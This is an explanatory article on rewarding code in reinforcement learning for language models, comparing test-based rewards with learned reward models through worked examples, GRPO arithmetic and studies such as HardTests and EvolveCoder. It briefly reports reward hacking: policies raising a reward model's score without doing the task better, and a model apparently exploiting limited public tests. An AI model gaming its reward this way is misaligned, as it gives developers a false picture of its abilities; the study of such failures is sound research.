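# Running tests or training a reward model: two ways to reward code in reinforcement learning

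## What are the two ways of rewarding code?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the attempt. Training then makes highly rated attempts more likely. Developers use this method to make large language models better at writing code. The model being trained is the *policy*, each program it writes for a practice task is a *rollout*, and whatever decides the reward for a rollout is the *verifier*.

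A verifier for code usually takes one of two forms. The developer can run each program on a listed set of inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, which gives a *test-based reward*. Or the developer can pass the program's text to a second neural network, a *reward model*, trained on examples to predict whether code is correct. These approaches can be called enumerative and learned verification, though the field has no settled names for the pair. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, class compilers and test runs as "tool-grounded" rewards and trained scorers as "learned evaluators". They regard running the code as the most faithful signal wherever tests exist. Running tests is also the usual choice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*,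 call training on unit tests (small automatic checks of a piece of code) a standard recipe.

### The training loop

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of training on such a task into four steps:

1. The policy samples a group of programs for the same task. Sampling involves chance, so the programs differ.
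2. The verifier gives each program a reward.
3. The training code compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes programs with above-average rewards more likely next time, and programs with below-average rewards less likely.

The loop then moves on to other tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 training steps to train R1-Zero, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

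The third step is where training methods differ. The one that matters most here is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* is

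$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A positive advantage pushes a program's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the largest-number task, and three of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for rewards of this kind as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ is the number of passes in a group of $G$ programs. In this example it is $\sqrt{15}/8$, or about 0.484. Each passing program therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about 1.29,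 and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so each program is scored only relative to the others in its group.

A passing program gets a larger advantage when fewer programs in its group pass. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, and if seven had passed, each of them would have had an advantage of 0.38. Every token (the small unit of text that a language model produces) in a program gets the same advantage, including tokens in lines that had nothing to do with whether the program passed.

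If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. When the policy solves a task 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight contain no success. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards the unanimous groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of 0.625 and −0.375 in the example.

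The formula is the same wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model to produce them, while most work on code uses tests.

### Eight programs, scored twice

A test suite is a list of pairs, each with an input $I_j$ and an expected output $O_j$. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, write the standard reward for a program $C$ in this way:

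$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every pair } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Exec is the program's output on that input. If any output is wrong, the program gets no reward. The same rule applies to larger tasks. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), the policy tries to repair a fault in an existing software project. The training code applies the repair to a fresh copy of the project, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 only if the tests that the fault had broken now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

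A less strict rule would reward a program according to the fraction of tests it passes. A group in which no program passes every test could then still produce an update. Li and colleagues compared the two rules across three base models and two training methods and found no reliable gain from partial credit. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 46.4% of test problems on the first attempt when trained with the all-or-nothing reward and 44.2% when trained with partial credit. The researchers' explanation is that the fraction of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct, and the example below includes a small case of this.

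A reward model takes the task and the program's text as input and produces one number in a single pass through the network, without running the program. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of the same name from examples of passing and failing programs. Its score is graded, so two programs that both fail the tests can still get different rewards.

Suppose the test suite for the largest-number task now has three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 3, [5] should give 5, and [2, 4, 9] should give 9. Suppose also that a reward model gives each of the same eight programs a score between 0 and 1. These scores are invented but plausible.

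| Program | What it does | Correct on every list? | Test reward | Advantage | Model score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts from the first number and keeps the larger at each step | Yes | 1 | 1.29 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| 2 | Deletes the smaller of the first two numbers until one is left | Yes | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 | −0.76 |
| 3 | Like program 1, but starts from zero | No | 1 | 1.29 | 0.3 | −0.38 |
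| 4 | Returns the first number | No | 0 | −0.77 | 0.3 | −0.38 |
| 5 | Returns the smallest number | No | 0 | −0.77 | 0.2 | −0.76 |
| 6 | Like program 1, but never looks at the last of several numbers | No | 0 | −0.77 | 0.8 | 1.51 |
| 7 | Returns the position of the largest number | No | 0 | −0.77 | 0.3 | −0.38 |
| 8 | Lacks a closing bracket and does not run | No | 0 | −0.77 | 0.2 | −0.76 |

Program 3 is wrong. Given the list [−4, −2], it returns 0, which is not in the list. But no test contains a list of only negative numbers, so the program passes and gets the same advantage as the two correct programs, 1.29. It is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the verifier accepts. With a perfect verifier, only programs 1 and 2 would have passed, and program 3 would have had an advantage of −0.58.

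Program 2 is correct but takes an unusual approach, and the reward model gives it a low score. It is a *false negative*, a correct program that the verifier rejects. A graded score needs a cut-off for rejection. In GRPO, the cut-off is the group average (0.4 here), because a score below it means a negative advantage. Training on these scores would make the model less likely to produce this correct solution.

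The reward model also has a false positive. It gives 0.8 to program 6, which differs from program 1 only in where its loop stops. The tests catch this bug because the third list has its largest number at the end. But the reward model marks down program 3, whose bug the tests miss. Starting from zero is a well-known mistake, and a network can learn to recognize it without a test that exposes it. Program 8 points to the risk that a reward model will give a high score to plausible code that can't run. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues added a syntax check in front of CodeScaler and set the reward to zero for any code that failed it.

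Tests can also produce false negatives. If someone had typed 8 as the expected output for [2, 4, 9], all three passing programs would fail, and the whole group of eight would score zero and contribute nothing to training.

These programs also show the partial-credit problem. Programs 4 and 6 each pass two of the three tests, so a reward based on the fraction passed would give them the same score. Yet program 6 needs one small repair, while program 4 has no logic for finding the largest number.

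### What "exhaustive" means, and what both rewards leave out

People sometimes describe test-based rewards as exhaustive, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. In the strict sense, *exhaustive testing* means trying every possible input up to a stated size. In the loose sense, it means running every test in the suite rather than a sample. The three tests above are exhaustive in the loose sense, and program 3 passes them all.

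Strict exhaustive testing would stop it. There are 21 + 441 + 9,261 = 9,723 lists of one to three whole numbers between −10 and 10, and a computer can run a short program on all of them in moments. Program 3 fails on [−1]. But this testing guarantees correctness only on the lists tested, so a program that fails only on lists of four numbers would still pass. The number of lists also grows very fast. If each number can take any of the roughly 4.3 billion values that fit in 32 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ lists of just two numbers.

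The goal is a program that gives the right output on every input the task allows, and neither reward measures this directly. A test-based reward checks only the inputs on a list, and Xu and colleagues note that it is reliable only if the list is complete and the expected outputs are right. A program that fails a trustworthy test is wrong, but one that passes every test has been shown to be right only on the inputs tested. A reward model's score is an estimate, so it can't prove a program either right or wrong. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that reward models are proxies and not ground truth.

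In one comparison run, Xu and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, basing the reward only on each problem's public tests. A program can pass all of these and still fail the hidden tests. The share of LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved on its first attempt, judged by the full test suite, rose from 25.6% to 32.1%, while its average on three other benchmarks rose only from 14.6% to 15.8%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had exploited the limited tests. That may be so, but the model had also trained on the same LiveCodeBench problems it was evaluated on, which would by itself produce some of the difference.

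### Why the choice matters

In training, a verifier's mistake feeds back into the policy, whereas in a one-off evaluation it distorts only one score. If program 3 earns an advantage of 1.29, the policy becomes more likely to write programs that start from zero, so more of the next group do, and those programs are rewarded again. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, with reward in place of fitness. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

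So the choice between tests and a reward model partly decides which errors get amplified, and developers disagree about it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI used predefined test cases for competition programming and did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It had seen policies learn to raise such a model's score without doing the task better, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a great deal of computing power. Zhu and colleagues worry instead that a policy that can learn only from tested problems will run short of problems, because good tests are scarce and expensive to write.

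## How is a test-based reward built, and how close can it come to exhaustive?

A test-based reward needs a set of inputs, an expected output for each, and a rule for comparing the expected output with the program's. A wrong program passes if none of the inputs exposes its errors. Mistakes in the expected outputs or the comparison rule make correct programs fail. When the possible inputs are small and simple, a computer can try all of them, which is exhaustive testing in the strict sense.

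### Trying every small input

Software engineers call this *bounded exhaustive testing*. A well-known tool for it, Korat (Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov, 2002), tests Java programs whose inputs must obey complicated rules.

Suppose the program being tested removes an item from a binary search tree, a structure of linked nodes that keeps smaller items to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. The programmer writes a function that checks whether a structure is a valid search tree, and sets a limit of three nodes holding items from 1 to 3. Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), counted 1,769,472 ways to fill in the fields of such a structure. Nearly all are invalid, for example because the links form a loop.

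Korat avoids most of these by recording which fields the checking function reads. If the function rejects a structure after reading only three fields, the other fields didn't affect the result, so Korat skips every structure that differs only in them. It also skips structures that are identical except for which node object is in which position. Fifteen trees remain, and pairing each with the three possible items gives 45 tests. With a limit of seven, Korat took under ten seconds to produce all 41,300 inputs for the functions that add and remove items.

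Korat checks a condition, so it needs no list of expected outputs. After the removal, the tree must still be valid and must no longer contain the item. For the largest-number task, the condition would be that the result is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it. Many tasks have no condition this easy to state, so the tester needs a *reference solution*, a trusted program that computes the expected output for each input.

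Testers who only try inputs up to a certain size rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, the idea that most bugs show up on at least one small input. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) gives a formal version, the regularity hypothesis, under which a program that passes every test up to the size limit also passes all larger tests.

The support for this idea is experimental. Marinov and colleagues made *mutants*, copies of a correct program with one small fault inserted, and looked for the smallest limit at which exhaustive testing caught them all. For the search tree, a limit of five was enough to run every line of code, but catching every mutant that behaved differently from the original took a limit of six. Generating and running these tests took less than 15 seconds. Exhaustive small suites also tended to do better than random suites with the same number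 of somewhat larger inputs. However, the programs were textbook data structures with small artificial faults, about as favorable a setting as the hypothesis could have.

### How quickly the inputs multiply

If each entry is a whole number from −3 to 3, there are 1 + 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,801 lists of zero to four numbers. There are 7¹⁰, or 282,475,249, lists of exactly ten numbers. At a million runs a second, testing a single rollout on all the ten-number lists would take almost five minutes.

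Inputs with more structure are far harder to test exhaustively. In *Growing A Test Corpus with Bonsai Fuzzing*, Vikram, Padhye and Sen (2021) wanted short test programs for compilers of ChocoPy, a teaching language based on Python. They considered programs with at most one user-defined name, two statements per block and two levels of nesting. There are about 10⁸⁵ such programs, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

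Short inputs can still be worth enumerating. Program 3 from the largest-number example starts from zero, so it fails on every list that contains only negative numbers. With values from −3 to 3, it fails on three of the seven one-number lists but only about one in 4,800 ten-number lists. Testing all the short lists is certain to expose the bug, whereas a hundred random ten-number lists would miss it 98% of the time.

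The small-scope hypothesis does not hold for faults that depend on input size. A correct but slow program gives the right answer on every small input but runs out of time on a large one. This matters for training because competition problems set time limits and language models often write slow solutions. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, a widely used set of competition problems, give correct answers but are too slow for the human-written tests.

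### Sampling, and the odds of missing a bug

The usual substitute for enumeration is a sample. Two testing tools show the contrast: as *Type Targeted Testing* (2014) explains, SmallCheck enumerates all possible inputs up to some depth, while QuickCheck generates them at random. If a bug shows on a share $s$ of inputs, one random test misses it with probability $1-s$, and $n$ independent random tests all miss it with probability

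$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-s)^n$$

A bug that appears on 1% of inputs gets past three tests 97% of the time and past 100 tests 37% of the time. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes 299 tests, or nearly 3,000 if the bug is ten times rarer.

The share $s$ depends on how the tester draws the inputs, as program 3 showed. One way to raise it is partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into kinds (all positive, all negative, mixed, a single number, repeated numbers) and draws at least one test from each. Any test from the all-negative kind catches program 3. Partition testing assumes that the program behaves alike on every input of a given kind, which is called the uniformity hypothesis.

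Another way is to work backwards from a likely mistake. He and colleagues give the example of a program that must add up the path lengths from every node in a tree of $n$ nodes to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. Random trees are shallow, so even with 100,000 nodes the naive program needs only about a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it needs about five billion. A random generator will almost never produce a chain, but someone who has thought about the naive program will write one straight away.

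Language models don't reliably do this unprompted. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. Where a negative number was a relevant input, the tests tried one only 23.8% of the time. The rate was 34.8% for null (a missing value) and 38.8% for empty inputs, compared with more than 93% for true-or-false inputs. The tests concentrated on ordinary inputs, as tests written by people also tend to do. Program 3 would pass a suite with this gap.

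Weak test suites became a prominent concern in 2023, when Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which adds many more test inputs to HumanEval and MBPP, two standard benchmarks of short Python problems. Ye, Liu and colleagues report in *Themis* (2026) that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 83.5% of MBPP problems by the original tests but 71.7% by the extended ones, so about one in seven of its apparent successes was wrong. On HumanEval, its score fell from 88.4% to 84.1%. Training data had the same weakness. In APPS, an older collection of problems, 60% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, according to He and colleagues.

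### HardTests: a suite built for training

He and colleagues built their pipeline to produce better tests for reinforcement learning. The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems from 13 programming-competition sites. Competition organizers usually keep their own tests private. A developer can submit a program to the site and get a true verdict, but this is far too slow for training. The pipeline therefore makes new tests, with GPT-4o writing most of the code:

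1. **Collect reference solutions.** About 68% of the problems came with at least one correct program written by a person. He and colleagues dropped the rest.
2. **Write a validator.** The language model reads the problem and writes a function that checks whether an input obeys its rules, such as the allowed range of each number.
3. **Generate inputs.** The model writes ten small inputs directly. It also writes a program that produces random inputs within the allowed ranges, which the pipeline runs 20 times. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a separate generator for each category instead, because random inputs might nearly all have the answer "no". Finally, it describes several flawed solutions, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each of those situations.
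4. **Discard invalid inputs.** The pipeline runs the validator on every input.
5. **Compute expected outputs.** Up to eight reference solutions run on the inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the inputs and the outputs they agree on.
6. **Choose a comparison.** For most problems, the program's output must match the expected text. About a quarter of problems (25.4%) accept more than one form of answer, such as a set in any order, and for these the model writes a special comparison function.

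The model writes generators because it has trouble writing large valid inputs directly. Random bytes rarely form a valid input either. In *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback*, Gopinath, Bendrissou and colleagues (2020) put the odds that four random bytes will spell the data fragment `[{}]` at one in four billion.

He and colleagues evaluated the tests by comparing their verdicts with official ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, so false positives lower it. *Recall* is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, so false negatives lower it. He and colleagues also compared the tests with the suites from CodeContests, which they had to partly rebuild, and from TACO, another large problem set.

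| Who wrote the programs | TACO precision / recall | CodeContests precision / recall | HardTests precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

HardTests had the best recall in every row and the best precision on all the model-written programs, but TACO had slightly higher precision on programs written by people. He and colleagues attribute the larger gains on weaker models to slow programs, which large inputs catch. Running out of time accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs, compared with 14.9% of people's.

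The generators account for most of the improvement. On the 7B model's programs, the ten small inputs alone gave a precision of 42.4%. Adding the random and by-category inputs raised it to 64.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79.2%. Recall barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.7%.

A test suite's average precision can hide much lower precision on the hardest problems. For the 7B model on problems in the upper difficulty levels, HardTests' precision was 55.9%, about three times TACO's 17.8%, but 44% of the programs it would reward were still wrong. This is partly because correct programs are rare on these problems. If only two programs in 100 are correct, a suite that accepts both and rejects 96 of the 98 wrong ones has a precision of just 50%. A suite's precision therefore tends to be lowest on the problems that the policy has yet to learn.

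He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, HardTests, keeping everything else the same. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, the untrained model solved 38.5% on the first attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with HardTests raised it to 39.4%. These differences are small for so few problems. The gap was clearer when the model had ten attempts at each problem. It then solved 56.2% (about 59 problems) before training, 57.1% (about 60) after training with TACO's tests and 64.8% (about 68) after training with HardTests.

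### When there is no reference solution

Nearly a third of the problems that He and colleagues collected had no reference solution. A *brute-force solution*, which tries every possibility and ignores speed, could take its place. For the largest-number task, it would compare each number with all the others and return one that nothing exceeds. Such a program is often easier to write correctly than a fast one. ALGO, a method published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, asks a language model to write both the brute-force solution and the input generators. He and colleagues discuss this option in an appendix, but their main pipeline doesn't use it.

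The idea is sensible, but its results so far are poor. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of generating tests with 13 language models, and counted a test as valid only if known correct programs all passed it. In the main results, which cover eight of the models, between 20% and 32% of ALGO's tests were valid, depending on the model. The range was 48% to 72% for the HardTests method, which works from a reference solution. Competition problems are hard enough that a model can misread the task or get even the slow solution wrong. A brute-force solution is also too slow to supply expected outputs for very large inputs, which are the ones that expose slow programs.

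### Using wrong programs to improve the tests

The HardTests pipeline asks a model to imagine flawed solutions. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, collect real ones. For each problem, eight language models write eight programs each, and all 64 programs run on all the current tests. The results show which programs the tests fail to tell apart. The pipeline then asks a language model for new tests in two ways:

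- It shows the model the two programs that pass the most tests and three that disagree with one another as much as possible, and asks for tests of cases that the suite doesn't yet cover.
- It shows the model five programs with nearly identical results, and asks for tests that at least one of them passes and at least one fails.

A filter removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, since these probably have wrong expected outputs. It also removes some of the tests that give the same results as others. After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had grown from about 11 to 35. The share of candidate programs that passed every test fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

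A fall like that could mean that the tests had become better at catching bugs, or that more of them were wrong. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove better verification, and they point to the results of training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on each round's data. The model's average score across five sets of benchmark results was 44.8 before training, 46.6 with the initial tests, and 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0 with the tests from the three later rounds. More than half of the total gain came after the initial tests, but the later rounds also had more problems (21,642 in the last, against 18,803 in the first), which may explain some of the later improvement.

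The 10% rule is rough. It would discard a valid test of a subtle case that only the best programs handle, and it can keep a wrong test if enough programs make the same error. Suppose the model that writes the tests makes the same mistake as program 3 and expects 0 for [−4, −2]. If a fifth of the candidates also start from zero, the test passes the filter and then rejects every correct program. Ruan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the tests are correct. *ACE* (2026) uses a looser filter that removes only the tests that every candidate fails. *Code-A1* (2026) trains the test writer itself by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for tests that make programs fail.

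A pipeline can also use wrong programs to decide which tests to drop. In Ye and colleagues' pipeline, Themis, as in HardTests, a model writes a validator and generators, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. Models of several sizes then write faulty solutions, imitating programmers at different skill levels, and Themis keeps the tests that catch them, along with some of the longest and shortest inputs. This cut the suites to about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of their former size. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the tests, the full suites caught 95.6% of wrong programs and the reduced ones 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for the original tests. Ye and colleagues produced these wrong programs the same way as the ones they used to choose the tests, so the result probably overstates how well the reduced suites work.

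### How many tests are enough?

Luo and colleagues give this question a mathematical form. They put the results in a table with a row for each known wrong program and a column for each test, writing 1 where the program fails and 0 where it passes. Here are the six wrong programs from the largest-number example, with a fourth test added:

| | [3, 1, 2] | [5] | [2, 4, 9] | [−4, −2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
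| Program 3 (starts from zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program 4 (first number) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 5 (smallest number) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 6 (skips the last number) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 7 (position) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Program 8 (does not run) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *rank* of such a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. This table has rank four. Adding a fifth test, [6], would leave the rank at four, because programs 7 and 8 would fail it and the rest would pass, just as with [5].

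A set of independent columns as large as the rank is always enough to reject every wrong program that the whole suite rejects. Every other column is a weighted sum of the chosen ones. A program that passes all the chosen tests has a 0 in each of their columns, so it also has a 0 in every other column and passes those tests too. The rank is only an upper limit on the number of tests needed, and fewer are often enough. In this example, [−4, −2] alone rejects all six programs.

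For the competition problems that Luo and colleagues studied, the rank was mostly below 20 and sometimes close to 30, which is consistent with the 20 or so tests that Themis keeps. This suggests that a well-chosen suite can be quite small, and that most tests in a suite of hundreds of random ones are redundant.

The limit applies only to the wrong programs and tests already in the table. A mistake that nobody has made yet has no row, so the chosen tests may miss it. This is a serious restriction in reinforcement learning, because the policy's mistakes change as the policy does.

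Luo and colleagues also used the table to build a stricter benchmark for test generators. Most wrong programs in a large collection share a few common bugs, so a generator can score well by catching only those. They selected 9,347 wrong programs, across 877 problems, whose patterns of failure overlap as little as possible. On 100 of these problems, one method rejected nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of the selected ones. The best combination, the HardTests method with Claude 4, rejected 63% of the selected programs, so even good automatic suites are far from exhaustive by this measure. The same method rejected 51% with GPT-4o, the model that He and colleagues used.

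### What wrong expected outputs do

If bugs get past a suite of 100 tests, the obvious remedy is to add more. That works only when the expected outputs are right. Suppose each expected output has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A correct program passes $n$ tests only if all $n$ outputs are right, so a reward that requires a pass on every test rejects it with probability

$$P(\text{reject a correct program}) = 1-(1-w)^n$$

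where $w$ is the chance that any one output is wrong. With 100 tests and $w$ = 1%, this is 63%. The next table sets this risk beside the chance of missing a bug.

| Number of tests | Misses a bug that shows on 1% of inputs | Rejects a correct program if 1% of outputs are wrong | Rejects a correct program if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 74% | 26% | 3% |
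| 100 | 37% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | 26% |

Adding tests removes false positives, but if some of the expected outputs are wrong, it also increases false negatives. With 100 tests, the risk of rejecting a correct program stays below 5% only if no more than about one expected output in 1,950 is wrong.

Real errors are rarely independent, so they usually do less damage than the formula suggests. A faulty reference solution may give wrong expected outputs for half the tests on one problem and affect no others. If that happened to one problem in 50, 1% of all expected outputs would be wrong, but only 2% of the problems would be affected. The recall figures are a better guide to the actual damage. HardTests rejected between 4% and 8% of correct programs, and TACO's tests rejected between 19% and 25%. Some of these rejections come from how the outputs are compared rather than from wrong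 expected outputs, as when a problem has several valid answers and the suite accepts only one.

A test with a wrong expected output fails every correct program for its task. Unless an incorrect program happens to pass, the group contributes nothing to training, however often the task comes up, as with the mistyped 8 in the earlier example. The result is worse if the wrong output matches a common bug, because training then rewards the bug. If the expected output for [−4, −2] were 0, only program 3 of the eight would pass. It would get an advantage of 2.65, while the two correct programs would get −0.38.

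Very weak tests can also leave a task with no training signal, because nearly every program passes. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a dataset with machine-written tests, the rewards soon rose to almost 1 and the advantages shrank to almost nothing. The model's average benchmark score fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7.

A task with a wrong test is harder to notice than one that gives every rollout a high reward, because a group of zeros could also mean the task is too difficult for the policy. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to check whether several known correct programs pass the test suite. Luo and colleagues use eight for each problem, picked from the fastest fifth, because slow programs time out on large inputs and make valid tests look wrong.

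## How is a reward model for code trained, and what does it learn?

Most reward models for code learn from test results, so a developer usually needs test suites to train one. Paul and Gurevych (2026) note in *Themis* (unrelated to the test pipeline of the same name) that earlier work on such models relied largely on feedback from running code.

### From test results to a score

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, followed what has become the standard recipe:

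1. **Sample programs.** For each of about 87,000 Python problems with machine-written tests, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs.
2. **Label them.** Each program ran on its problem's tests, about 16 on average, and its label was the share it passed.
3. **Pair them.** The better program in a pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. The other had to pass at least one test, because programs that pass none often have only a small syntax error or a missing package.
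4. **Train the scorer.** A copy of the same 7B model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, learned to give the better program in each pair the higher score.

This produced about 307,000 pairs from 46,618 problems. The other problems had no pair that met the rule. Training took 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The last step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ are the scores of two programs, the predicted probability that $a$ is the better one is

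$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is $-\ln P$ for the program that did better on the tests.

In the largest-number example, program 1 is correct and program 5 returns the smallest number. If the scorer starts by giving them 0.4 and 1.2, the formula puts the probability that program 1 is better at 31%, and the loss is 1.17. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength proportional to $1-P$, so pairs in the wrong order change the scorer most.

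The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore does not correspond to any particular probability that a program is correct. This is not a problem in GRPO, which also uses only the differences between scores within a group.

The pairing rule affects what the scorer can learn. Of the five wrong programs that fail at least one of the three original tests, only program 5 qualifies for a pair. Programs 4 and 6 are excluded because they pass two tests, which is too close to a full pass, and programs 7 and 8 because they pass none. This leaves three pairs, in which programs 1, 2 and 3 are each preferred to program 5. Program 6, with its small bug at the end of the loop, never appears. Program 3, which wrongly starts from zero, appears only as the preferred program and is never paired with a correct one.

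### A score or a written verdict

A model trained in this way is a *scalar* scorer, because it outputs a single number. A *generative* verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It might trace program 3 on the list [−4, −2], compute the result as 0 and reject the program. A scalar scorer has to detect the mistake in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

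*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) reports that scalar models are still the more common choice for code, but that they are brittle because rewriting a program without changing what it does can change its score. Generative verifiers take more compute to train, usually by reinforcement learning, and the reasoning they write doesn't always determine their verdict.

During training, a scalar scorer gives each rollout a reward directly. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' generative verifiers instead choose the best program from a list, so ranking a group of rollouts means comparing every pair and counting wins, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight.

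### Labels inherit the tests' errors

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sampled programs are correct, and that the test suite accepts all of them along with 15% of the 800 wrong ones. It accepts 320 programs, and only 200 of these are correct. So just 62.5% of the "positive" labels are right, which is the suite's precision on these samples. In general, if a share $p$ of the samples is correct and the suite accepts every correct program and a share $f$ of the wrong ones,

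$$\text{share of positive labels that are right} = \frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

An error rate of 15% is realistic for machine-written tests. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) measured suites written by a specialized 8B model on an extended version of the HumanEval benchmark. They accepted 16.5% of wrong programs and also rejected 22.7% of correct ones. If 20% of samples are correct, these rates leave 54% of positive labels right. Pairing accepted and rejected programs at random would then give the following mix:

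| Program labeled better | Program labeled worse | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 51% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43% |
| Correct | Correct | 3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 3% |

Few of the pairs rank a wrong program above a correct one. The bigger problem is that 43% of all pairs compare two wrong programs, which teaches the reward model to score programs whose bugs the tests miss above programs whose bugs they catch. A reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in the test suite.

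Cleaner tests produce better reward models. The language model that wrote Zeng and colleagues' tests guessed the expected outputs, often wrongly. Zeng and colleagues therefore had a larger model write one program per problem and deleted every test that this program failed. They trained one reward model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compared them by best-of-N selection (sampling N programs and keeping the one the reward model ranks highest). With 16 programs from Llama-3.1-8B, filtering raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.7. With programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average rose less, from 56.6 to 57.6, and scores on HumanEval fell.

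But if the larger model's program has a bug, the filter deletes the correct tests that expose it, and the reward model learns the larger model's mistake.

### Can a reward model average the errors out?

A reward model may still become more accurate than the tests it learned from, because it learns from thousands of tasks and does best by finding patterns that hold across them, while each test suite covers only one. Suppose programs that start from zero turn up in 20 tasks where this is a bug, and each task's suite has an independent 15% chance of missing it. On average, three suites accept the bug and 17 reject it, and the chance that more than half miss it is only about one in 26,000. The simplest pattern for the model to learn is that starting from zero is a mistake, and it will then give such programs lower scores even on the three tasks whose tests they pass.

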